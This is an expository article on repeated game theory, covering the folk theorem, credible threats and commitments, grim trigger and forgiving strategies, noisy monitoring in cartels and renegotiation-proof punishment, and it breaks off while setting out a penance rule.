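# How one defection can break a cooperative equilibrium in a repeated game of threats

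## Repeated games, threats and commitments

A repeated game models a situation in which the same players repeatedly face the same choice, such as two firms that set prices every month or two states that share a river. Because each player can respond later to what the other does now, they can keep to arrangements that neither would honour if they met only once. An *agreed rule* is the pattern of play that the players expect of one another, including the response to a breach. A *deviation*, or defection, is an action that departs from the rule. The other players must then either respond to the deviation or let it pass, and either choice may end the cooperation that the rule protected.

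The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy later opportunities for agreement that are worth more than the immediate gain. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), game theory was not yet advanced enough to state this precisely, let alone prove it.

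### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs temptation (T = 5), reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, with 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Two players who meet once therefore defect and get 1 each, though both could have had 3. Mutual defection is this game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

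Now suppose the players meet repeatedly, with no known last round. The table describes the *stage game*, the single-round game they play each time. A strategy becomes a complete plan that specifies an action for every possible history of play. One such plan is "always defect". Another is "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever", which is a *trigger strategy*.

To compare plans, a player must add up payoffs that arrive at different times. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A patient player has δ near 1. δ can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. A payoff of x in every round is worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 30 and permanent defection 10. Multiplying these totals by (1 − δ) gives the averages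 per round, 3 and 1.

The *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible, so it limits how severely they can punish a player who breaks a rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose opponent always defects gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting guarantees at least 1 whatever the opponent does, so the minmax payoff is 1.

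### What repetition permits

The central result on such games is the folk theorem, which game theorists knew informally before anyone claimed credit for it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) starts from its classical form. If the players are patient enough, some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields any combination of average payoffs that a mixture of stage-game outcomes can produce, provided every player gets more than their minmax payoff. In the proof, everyone follows the agreed actions until somebody deviates, and from then on the others hold the deviator to the minmax payoff. The deviator gains for one round and loses in every later one, and for a patient player the losses outweigh the gain. How much patience this takes depends on the payoffs. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, constant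 defection is the only equilibrium outcome when the discount factor δ is below one half.

A known final round can also break cooperation. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so both defect. They then have no future cooperation to protect in round 99, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin add that people nonetheless seem to cooperate in long finite games, perhaps because each is unsure what kind of player the other is.

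Permanent cooperation at 3 each satisfies the theorem's condition, and so do many less attractive rules. Suppose player 1 may defect in every second round while player 2 must always cooperate. Player 1 then averages 4 and player 2 averages 1.5. Player 2 is exploited in half the rounds, but a patient player 2 complies because the alternative is an average of 1.

*Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, a dialogue on the web forum LessWrong, describes a far worse case. A hundred prisoners each set a dial between 30 and 100 degrees, and the temperature of their room is the average of the dials. The rule is that everyone chooses 99, and if anyone goes lower, everyone chooses 100 in the next round. A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 cools the room by 0.69 degrees for one round and heats it by a full degree for the next, so a patient prisoner leaves the dial alone. The rule is therefore a Nash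 equilibrium, even though nobody benefits from it. Readers of the dialogue objected that real prisoners would soon rebel, and they have a point. Two prisoners who kept their dials at 30 would endure only 98.6 degrees, even if the other 98 punished them forever. The rule is still a Nash equilibrium, because that only requires that no one can gain by deviating alone.

So the folk theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation in particular. Repetition makes many rules possible, good and bad, and the theorem does not predict which one a group will adopt. That depends on factors outside the theorem, such as history, negotiation or habit.

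### A threat that nobody would carry out

The short proof has a gap. Holding a deviator to the minmax payoff may also hurt the punishers, so they may prefer not to do it when the time comes. Nash equilibrium does not rule this out, because it requires optimal choices only in situations that the players actually reach, and a successful threat never has to be carried out. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, the *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories with deviations.

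In a one-shot *threat game*, a threatener demands a concession worth 2 from a target. The target yields or refuses. If it refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat, which lowers the threatener's payoff by 1 and the target's by 4, or does nothing.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target yields | 2 | −2 |
| Target refuses, threat carried out | −1 | −4 |
| Target refuses, threat not carried out | 0 | 0 |

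Backward induction solves the game by starting with the last decision. After a refusal, the threatener would get −1 from carrying out the threat and 0 from doing nothing, so it does nothing. The target foresees this and refuses, because refusing yields 0 and complying yields −2. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, so the threat does not change what the target does.

In another Nash equilibrium, the threatener plans to carry out the threat and the target yields. Yielding gives the target −2 instead of −4, and the threatener cannot do better than 2. But this equilibrium depends on a threat that the threatener would not carry out if the target refused to yield.

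The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* lists ways to make such a threat *credible*, so that others have reason to believe the threatener would carry it out. A threatener who meets the same people repeatedly can carry out earlier threats. A threatener can also remove the option of backing down, or attach a penalty to doing so. And some people punish others even when this leaves them worse off. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people typically reject unfair ones.

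The folk theorem still holds under the stricter standard in most cases. Fudenberg and Maskin proved it for any two-player game with patient players, since a player who fails to punish can be punished in turn. With three or more players, they needed a further condition to ensure that the group could reward those who had punished. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the stage game. If each player expects the other to defect from now on, defecting is the best response for both.

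### Threats, promises and commitments

This vocabulary comes largely from Schelling (1980), whose *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960. A *commitment* is a prior act or trait that makes a player follow a stated course even when departing from it would benefit them. The plain form is unconditional and works like moving first. For example, a buyer who can make one truly final offer leaves the seller to take it or lose the sale. A *threat* is a commitment to respond to a certain action by the other player in a way the threatener would then rather not, as when a householder tells a trespasser that he will shoot. Schelling uses "warning" for statements about what one would want to do anyway, such as telling the trespasser that the police are on their way.

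A promise is a commitment to another party, who can enforce it or release the promiser from it. People need promises wherever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, points out that a threat is burdensome when it fails, because the threatener then has to act on it, while a promise is burdensome when it succeeds.

In practice, threats and promises usually come together. If the target in the threat game expected to suffer the harm even after paying, it would face −6 for yielding and −4 for refusing, and would refuse. The demand works only with an implied promise not to harm a target that pays. A trigger strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma likewise combines a promise to cooperate with a cooperator and a threat to defect against a defector. Schelling concluded that threat and promise are best seen as two aspects of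 one tactic, selective and conditional self-commitment.

A commitment makes a threat credible if the threatener would lose more by backing down than by carrying out the threat. In the threat game, carrying out the threat loses the threatener 1. Suppose it arranges to lose some amount, perhaps in public standing, if it backs down. Any penalty above 1 makes carrying out the threat the better choice after a refusal, and the target, knowing this, yields. If the threatener would lose 10 instead of 1 by carrying out the threat, the penalty would have to exceed 10, but the threat would work just as well. This is why Schelling and Slantchev both reject the common view that a threat is believable only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener.

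### Upholding a rule and extracting concessions

Threats play two different roles in repeated games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player threatens to stop cooperating, and if both believe the threat, they each get 3 a round instead of 1. The threat upholds a rule that benefits both players. In the threat game, a successful threat moves 2 from the target to the threatener and creates no joint gain. This threat fails if the game is played once but can succeed if it is repeated.

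Suppose the target pays in every round and the threatener carries out the threat after any refusal, but if the threatener ever fails to carry it out, the target never pays again. After a refusal, the threatener can spend 1 now to keep an income of 2 in every later round, or do nothing and lose that income. Carrying out the threat is worthwhile if −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ) is above zero, which is true when δ exceeds one third. The target pays because refusing would bring a payoff of −4 and then the same demands as before. Extortion is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium too. It is also an equilibrium for the target never to pay and the threatener never to do harm, so repetition again does not determine which equilibrium the players reach.

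Schelling explained that in negotiations that continue over time, a party has reason to carry out a threat because doing so makes its future threats believable, rather than because of what it gains on this occasion. The same reasoning applies equally to a police force and a protection racket. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists the ability to make commitments among the capabilities that cooperation needs, and cautions that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones.

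A threat can enforce a cooperative rule or extort a target. If players stop believing the threat behind a cooperative rule, all of them may end up worse off, but if they stop believing an extortionist, the target is better off. What counts as a deviation depends on how the target normally responds to extortion. Refusing to pay is a deviation if the target usually pays, while making a concession is a deviation if the target's policy is never to pay.

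### The argument that one deviation endangers the rule

With these pieces in place, the worry about a single defection can be set out in steps.

1. Players follow the agreed rule because they expect a deviation to bring a costly response.
2. When someone deviates, the other players must either give that response or withhold it.
3. If they give it, cooperation stops, at least for a time.
4. If they withhold it, players believe less in the threat and have less reason to follow the rule.
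5. So a single deviation endangers the rule, whichever course the others take.

This reconstruction draws on the theory of repeated games and Schelling's account of threats. It is not a theorem, and each of its premises can fail.

Some rules do not need a threat. Once two people have agreed where to meet for dinner, neither gains by going somewhere else, and Schelling noted that such agreements enforce themselves. Premise 1 holds only where people are tempted to cheat, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

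Premise 2 assumes that everyone can see when someone has deviated. Slantchev describes "salami tactics", a series of steps each too small to trigger the threatened response. If the others cannot tell which step broke the rule, they may never face a clear choice about whether to respond. Schelling's remedy was to threaten a small penalty for each small breach, which is more credible than threatening one enormous penalty at the end.

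The interruption in premise 3 may be short. A punishment need only last long enough to wipe out the deviator's gain, and then the players can cooperate again. The interruption also may not damage the rule, since players who punish on schedule are following it and giving everyone fresh evidence that the threat was real. They lose payoffs for some rounds, but they can still believe that the rule will be followed.

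Premise 4 is the most contestable, and the standard theory gives it little direct support. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, withholding a punishment is another deviation, for which the strategies already prescribe a response. Players don't revise their opinions of each other, and they still expect everyone to follow the strategies from that point. In *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, one speaker asks whether a person who has just seen a violation shouldn't expect more violations, and the other concedes that this is a real limitation of Nash equilibrium as a tool. Schelling assumed that people do revise their opinions. He thought a concession may expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make the adversary sceptical of the next one, although a good enough excuse could limit the damage. Making premise 4 precise requires a model in which players are unsure what kind of opponent they face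 and learn from what that opponent does.

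## How one deviation ends cooperation under a trigger rule

The effect of a single defection on cooperation depends on the response the rule prescribes. The harshest response is the *grim trigger*, under which both players cooperate until either one defects, and then both defect forever. One deviation therefore ends cooperation permanently, so the third premise of the argument holds in full under this rule.

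### When permanent punishment deters

A player who keeps cooperating under the grim trigger gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14, so the threat deters defection by a wide margin. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.67, so the rule cannot sustain cooperation.

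This calculation compares cooperation with only one alternative, defecting now and following the rule from then on. There are endless others, such as waiting until round 50 to defect or defecting in a complicated pattern, but the *one-shot deviation principle* makes it unnecessary to check them. In a discounted repeated game like this one, strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when no player, after any history, can gain by departing from their strategy for a single round and then returning to it.

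To see why, suppose that a plan of several deviations were profitable. Very distant payoffs have almost no weight, so a version of the plan that stops after a finite number of rounds would also be profitable. If the last deviation in that version is profitable on its own, it is the single-round deviation we need. If it isn't, the player can drop it without loss and check the one before. By working backwards this way, the player must eventually reach a profitable single deviation, because otherwise the plan would not have been profitable.

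There are only two kinds of history to check under the grim trigger. If nobody has defected, the condition above applies. If somebody has, both players defect forever, and neither can gain by departing from that, because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the stage game. For this to hold, each player must switch to defection after their own defection as well as the other's. Otherwise, a deviator's strategy would require cooperating in the next round against an opponent who was already punishing, and the deviator would do better to defect.

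### Shorter and less certain punishments

Permanent punishment is often more than the players need. Suppose both defect for k rounds after a deviation and then cooperate again. The deviator gains T − R at once and loses R − P in each of the next k rounds, so the rule deters if

(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)(R − P) ≥ T − R.

With the standard payoffs, R − P and T − R both equal 2, so the condition holds when the discount terms sum to at least 1. At δ = 0.9, one round of punishment gives 0.9, which is just short, and two rounds give 1.71. A player who deviates and is punished for two rounds gains 2 and loses 3.42. The grim trigger would raise the loss to 18, but two rounds are already enough to deter deviation.

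Punishment can also be uncertain. Suppose that after a defection the players switch to permanent defection with probability q, and otherwise carry on as if nothing had happened. (They would need something like a coin toss that both can see, so that each knows which course the other is taking.) The expected loss is then q × δ(R − P)/(1 − δ), and it outweighs the gain when

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

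With the standard payoffs this reduces to (1 − δ)/δ.

| Discount factor δ | Rounds of certain punishment needed | Probability of permanent punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Unlimited | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.01 |

If a single defection does not raise a player's expected payoff, then by the one-shot deviation principle a series of defections does not either. This holds even for a player who got away with the first one, because each new attempt carries the same risk as the last.

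The last column is relevant to the fourth premise, that withholding a punishment weakens the rule. Suppose everyone was certain of punishment, but the others let a defection pass, and everyone now thinks the chance of punishment next time is one half. The rule survives at δ = 0.9, because one half is more than four times the chance needed to deter defection, but it fails at δ = 0.6, where the chance needed is two thirds. More patient players can therefore sustain cooperation with less certainty of punishment. These figures take the chance of punishment as given and don't show whether the injured side would carry it out.

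### Doubt about the other player's patience

The thresholds so far are based on the assumption that each player knows the other's discount factor. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) drops that assumption. Its Prisoner's Dilemma has a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, which lowers the grim trigger threshold from one half to one third. Each player either follows the grim trigger or always defects, and neither knows in advance which the other will do.

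Opening with cooperation is now a risk. Against a player who always defects, it yields 0 instead of 1 in the first round, after which both defect. Against a grim trigger player, it yields 3 in every round instead of 4 once and 1 thereafter. Maor and Solan showed that a player with discount factor δ should cooperate only if the probability that the other will cooperate is at least (1 − δ)/(2δ). For δ = 3/4 this minimum is 1/6, because the possible gain is much larger than the one-round loss. For δ = 1/2 it is 1/2. For δ = 1/4 the formula gives 3/2, which no probability can reach, so the player should not cooperate.

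Two patient players may therefore still fail to cooperate. A patient player will defect if she thinks the other is probably impatient, or is probably patient but likely to doubt her patience. Further levels of beliefs about beliefs matter in the same way. In an extreme example from Maor and Solan, every player with a discount factor of 3/4 is sure that the other's is 1/4. If two such players meet, both defect from the start, though each is patient enough to cooperate for ever.

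Even reasonable beliefs can support more than one equilibrium. In another example, each player's discount factor is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 with equal probability. In one equilibrium, everyone at 1/2 or above cooperates, so a random pair cooperates with probability 4/9. In a second equilibrium, only players at 3/4 cooperate, and the probability falls to 1/9. Players at 1/2 do not cooperate in the second equilibrium because they expect others at 1/2 not to cooperate.

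The grim trigger is also fragile because a player who defects in the first round out of doubt sets off the same permanent punishment as one who defects out of greed. Maor and Solan chose the rule for its simplicity and say that it does not always produce the most cooperation. They describe a case in which players can cooperate after a short signalling phase, even though there is no cooperative equilibrium in grim trigger strategies. They also cite a 2011 result by Chassang and Takahashi that grim trigger equilibria are not the most robust way to sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when payoffs are slightly uncertain.

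The most impatient player looks only one round ahead and gives no weight to later punishment. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studied repeated games among AI agents with private discount factors. Agents that predict only their opponents' next move and respond round by round still settle close to an equilibrium of the stage game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. Kang argues that we should not expect such agents to reach equilibria that depend on future punishment.

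### Mistakes

So far every defection has been deliberate, so if the punishment deters players, nobody defects. The grim trigger is then never set off and doesn't lower anyone's payoff. But if players can defect by accident, they can set it off even when the punishment deters deliberate defection, and their payoffs can fall.

Suppose each player errs in 1% of rounds, doing the opposite of what they intended. The chance that at least one of them errs in a given round is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. Under the grim trigger, that mistake ends cooperation for good, so the chance that the two players are still cooperating after 100 rounds is about 13%.

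The table below gives the average payoff per round, weighted by the discount factor, when both players make such mistakes. The figures for the two-round punishment apply if a mistake during the punishment does not prolong it.

| Rule | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2.69 | 1.69 |
| Two rounds of punishment | 2.93 | 2.92 |

Without mistakes, all four figures would be 3. The grim trigger does worst among the most patient players, who also need it least. They give more weight to distant rounds, and most of those rounds come after cooperation has collapsed.

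### Rules that recover

The best-known alternative is *tit-for-tat*, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran, against 13 other entries in the first and 62 in the second. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) point out in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* that those tournaments had no errors, which hid a weakness in tit-for-tat. The table shows the moves of two players, A and B, after A defects by mistake in round 2, with C for cooperation and D for defection. The lower half shows *win-stay, lose-shift*, in which a player repeats the last move after a payoff of T or R and switches after P or S.

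| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, A | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| Tit-for-tat, B | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, A | C | D (mistake) | D | C | C | C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, B | C | C | D | C | C | C |

After one accidental defection under tit-for-tat, each player punishes the other's last punishment, so they alternately earn 5 and 0, an average of 2.5. This continues until someone makes another mistake. If the player who is due to defect cooperates by accident, cooperation returns. If the player who is due to cooperate defects by accident, both defect until one of them slips again. Over an endless game, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, so the average payoff is (R + S + T + P)/4, or 2.25. This is true however rare the mistakes are, because rarer mistakes disrupt cooperation less often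 but also take longer to restore it. Hauert and Stenull (2002), in *Simple Adaptive Strategy Wins the Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that two players who chose by tossing coins would do equally well.

The same weakness appears in evolving populations. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) examines fixed rules that react only to the other player's last move. Under these rules, repeating the game strongly favours cooperation if players never make errors, but gives it no advantage if any error is possible.

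One remedy is to forgive at random. In *generous tit-for-tat*, a player who has just suffered a defection cooperates anyway with a fixed probability g. With g = 1/4, a mistake leads to three retaliations on average before someone forgives and cooperation resumes. But too much forgiveness makes defection worthwhile. A player who defects once and then cooperates gains T − R = 2 now and, with probability 1 − g, loses R − S = 3 in the next round when the other retaliates. Deterrence therefore requires 3δ(1 − g) ≥ 2, so at δ = 0.9 players can forgive at most about 26% of defections.

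A player can also use tit-for-two-tats, retaliating only after two defections in a row. An opponent who defects every second round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 per round, while the player averages 1.5. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes tit-for-two-tats as much more forgiving of mistakes than tit-for-tat and still resistant to exploitation, which overstates its resistance.

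Win-stay, lose-shift corrects mistakes fastest. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) called it Pavlov and reported its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations. After A's slip in the table, A has received 5 and repeats the defection, while B has received 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection.

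But with the standard payoffs, a single round of punishment is too weak to deter defection, as shown earlier. A player who defects against win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 at once and loses 2δ a round later, which is less than 2 for any δ below 1. Imhof and colleagues state that in an endless game with rare mistakes, a player who always defects does better against win-stay, lose-shift than players using that strategy do against one another if (P + T)/2 is greater than R. With the standard payoffs, (1 + 5)/2 is 3, the same as R, so this example is exactly on the boundary.

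The rule works when cheating is less tempting. If cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, one round of punishment deters cheating when δ(b − c) ≥ c, which requires b to be more than twice c. Imhof and colleagues found the same boundary in a model of evolving populations that included unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift took over when b/c was above 2, and unconditional defection took over when it was below 2. Tit-for-tat never took over, but without it the boundary rose to 3 or more. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reports consistent results for learning agents that remember one round. When mistakes are rare, only three deterministic rules are best responses to themselves: always defect, a one-round version of the grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. When b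 is exactly twice c, the grim version can be stable but win-stay, lose-shift cannot.

Win-stay, lose-shift repairs mistakes when both players move at once. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, if players take turns, every stable cooperative rule based only on the previous round requires them to randomise after mutual defection, with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate.

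With the standard payoffs and no mistakes beyond the one under study, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | What follows one mistaken defection | Lowest δ at which the rule deters |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Mutual defection for ever | 0.50 |
| Two rounds of punishment | Two rounds of mutual defection | 0.62 |
| Tit-for-tat | Alternating retaliation until another mistake | 0.67 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/4 | Three retaliations on average | 0.89 |
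| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | None below 1 |

The game and its payoffs are the same in every row, but one defection ends cooperation for good only under the grim trigger. The collapse therefore comes from the punishment the players chose, not from repetition itself. Players who want to recover from mistakes must usually accept a weaker deterrent, which works only if they are more patient or less tempted. But a two-round punishment ends sooner than tit-for-tat's and also deters players who are too impatient for tit-for-tat to deter.

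A rule that uses more of the history can ease the trade-off further. Hauert and Stenull designed a strategy called Adaptor, which keeps a running score of past outcomes and cooperates only while the score stays within a set range. They tested it with a temptation payoff of 4, a 1% error rate and interactions of ten rounds on average. Two Adaptor players averaged 2.97 each a round, and two win-stay, lose-shift players averaged 2.95. An unconditional defector averaged 2.57 against win-stay, lose-shift but only 1.32 against Adaptor. But a run of mistakes could lock two Adaptor players into mutual defection, which lowered their payoffs in interactions of more than about 500 rounds.

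### When players cannot see each other's moves

In all of these cases the players at least know that a defection has occurred, but firms in a cartel often don't. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when someone overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms restrict output while the price stays above a trigger level. When it drops below that level, they all switch to the larger Cournot output, which is the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again.

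If the punishing price wars last long enough, no firm overproduces, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms can work this out, but they must still fight each one, because if they excused low prices, overproducing would become profitable and the cartel would fail.

The Prisoner's Dilemma can illustrate the size of this loss if its payoffs are treated as averages and δ is 0.9. In this example, the price falls below the trigger level with probability 10% when both players cooperate and 50% when one of them defects. A defector gains 2 at once but raises the chance of a punishment by 40 percentage points. Allowing for later punishments too, a four-round punishment lowers each player's payoff by 5.25, measured from the round in which it begins. The expected loss from defecting is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.25 = 1.89, which is too small to deter defection. With a fifth round, the punishment lowers each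 player's payoff by 5.98 and the expected loss rises to 2.15, which is enough. The players then cooperate for ten rounds on average, punish for five and start again. They spend a third of their time in punishment although nobody ever cheats, and their average payoff is 2.46 instead of 3.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti showed in 1986 that, to reduce such losses, it is generally more efficient to punish severely on stronger evidence than to punish mildly on weaker evidence. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) reproduces Pearce's later explanation that a wider range of triggering prices is worse at separating good behaviour from bad.

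In the example, suppose the players lower the trigger price so that the market price falls below it in only 1% of rounds when both cooperate and 15% when one defects. Most defections now go unpunished, so the punishment must last 19 rounds to deter defection. But it begins so rarely that the players spend only about a sixth of their time in it, and their average payoff rises to 2.86.

So when evidence is noisy, players can tolerate errors by requiring strong evidence before they punish, but this may deter defection only if the punishment is severe. They can't raise the standard of proof without limit, because deterring a defection that is almost never punished would take a larger penalty than they can impose. If the evidence is poor enough, no punishment deters defection. For example, if a defection had raised the chance of a low price only from 10% to 30%, even permanent punishment would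 not have deterred a player with δ = 0.9.

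## Whether the injured side would carry out the punishment

Punishing a deviation often hurts the injured player too. Under the grim trigger strategy, a single defection leaves the injured player with 1 per round forever instead of 3.

In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the victim would not gain by withholding the punishment alone. But the players may both prefer to call it off together, and subgame perfection rules out only gains from one player deviating alone. An agreement to drop the punishment after a deviation because everyone would gain is called *renegotiation*. A rule is *renegotiation-proof* if the players would never want to make such an agreement.

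### Punishing those who fail to punish

One remedy for a reluctant punisher is to threaten the punisher as well. But somebody must then be willing to carry out that second punishment, which may require a third to enforce it. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which a punisher gets −2 a round to hold the offender to 0. If each player would get 0.5 a round under the agreed rule, the punisher loses 2.5 a round by punishing and the offender loses only 0.5, so each punishment must last about five times as long as the one it enforces.

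Only players who do not discount the future could make such threats, because discounting gives the later rounds of a very long punishment almost no weight. At δ = 0.9, it takes three rounds of punishment to deter a deviation that gains 1. The punisher would lose about 6.8 over those rounds but only 4.5 from losing 0.5 in every later round, so it would rather accept the permanent loss.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that n players can replace this escalating series with just n + 1 paths: one for normal play and one punishment for each player. If a player breaks the rule, resists their own punishment or fails to punish someone else, the others start that player's punishment from the beginning. Abreu proved that these simple schemes can produce every outcome that any subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies can. An *optimal penal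 code* punishes each player with the subgame perfect equilibrium that is worst for them, whatever their offence.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's scheme for two players, both players respond to a deviation by holding down each other's payoffs for a fixed number of rounds, then return to cooperation. Any further deviation restarts the count.

One example adds a third action, "attack", to the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. An attacker gets −2 whatever the other player does. A player who faces an attack gets 0, or −2 if they attack too. After any deviation, both players must attack for one round and then cooperate again. If either fails to attack, both must attack in the next round.

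- A player who defects during cooperation gains 2 at once, then gets −2 instead of 3 in the next round, which is a loss of 5δ.
- A player who should attack but doesn't also gains 2, by getting 0 instead of −2, and then loses 5δ because the attack round is repeated.

Neither departure benefits a player if δ is at least 0.4. The grim trigger requires δ to be at least 0.5, so this rule can sustain cooperation between players who are too impatient for the grim trigger. Nobody would attack if the game had only one round, but here attacking is worth the immediate loss because it is the only way back to cooperation.

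With three or more players, there may be no set of actions that simultaneously holds every player to their minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on them. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore rewarded the punishers instead. The other players hold the deviator to the minmax payoff for some rounds, then receive a small permanent bonus that the deviator does not get. Anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target and loses the bonus.

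This scheme fails if the group cannot reward some members without rewarding the deviator. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each choose one of two options. All three get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they also get 0 themselves, and any later reward for them would also go to the deviator. No subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are.

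In the usual proof for a two-player game, the victim is willing to punish only because the offender would otherwise punish the victim for not doing so, according to a review of the economist Eric van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989). But an offender who has just been let off has little reason to object.

### The case for forgiving

Suppose two players follow the grim trigger with δ = 0.9, and one defects. The rest of the game is then worth 10 to each if they carry out the punishment and 30 if they ignore the defection and cooperate again. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that players who could talk would choose the punishment. They also saw an inconsistency in the usual argument for the grim trigger, because players who believe they can sustain cooperation have no reason to abandon it after one defection.

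But a player who expects forgiveness will defect. Defecting once and then cooperating earns 5 + 27 = 32, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. Both players can make this calculation in every round, so if they always forgive, both defect in every round and get 10 each.

Ray's lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006) give an example in which the players play this game twice.

| | A | B | C |
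|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both play B, neither gains by changing, and the same is true if both play C. The players can therefore agree to play A in the first round, then B if both complied and C if either did not. Cheating gains a player 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so the agreement is subgame perfect if the discount factor δ is at least one half. But if the players can talk again before the second round, both will prefer B to C whatever happened in the first. The threat of C is then not credible, so neither player will choose A in the first round, and both do worse than if they could not talk after the game began.

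The threat fails because both players can see in advance that they would want to cancel the punishment. This differs from the worry that a victim who lets a defection pass will look weak, because here neither player learns anything new about the other.

### Testing a rule for renegotiation

Farrell and Maskin proposed a test for this weakness, and Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently proposed the same one. A subgame perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never prescribes, after any history, play that is worse for both players than what it prescribes after some other history. The grim trigger fails because both players get 1 after a defection and 3 otherwise. Permanent defection passes because it prescribes the same play after every history, so the players have nothing better to switch to. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap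 Talk* (2025) still uses this definition and also notes that always playing a stage-game equilibrium satisfies it.

The test depends on a view of how far the past can influence what people do. If past actions could not affect later play, no threat would work and repetition could not support cooperation. Subgame perfection allows the past to lead players into a future that all of them dislike. Farrell and Maskin take a middle position, in which the past can decide between futures that the players rank differently but cannot make both players accept a future when they both prefer another that the rule makes available.

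So a punishment can survive renegotiation if the victim prefers it to forgiveness.

### A punishment that the victim wants to keep

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players can use a punishment that the injured side would carry out. If A defects, A must then cooperate for one round while B defects, after which both cooperate again. If A defects in the punishment round, the punishment starts again.

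| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | D (deviation) | C (penance) | C |
| B's move | C | C | D | C |
| Payoffs, A then B | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

Three conditions must hold for this to work.

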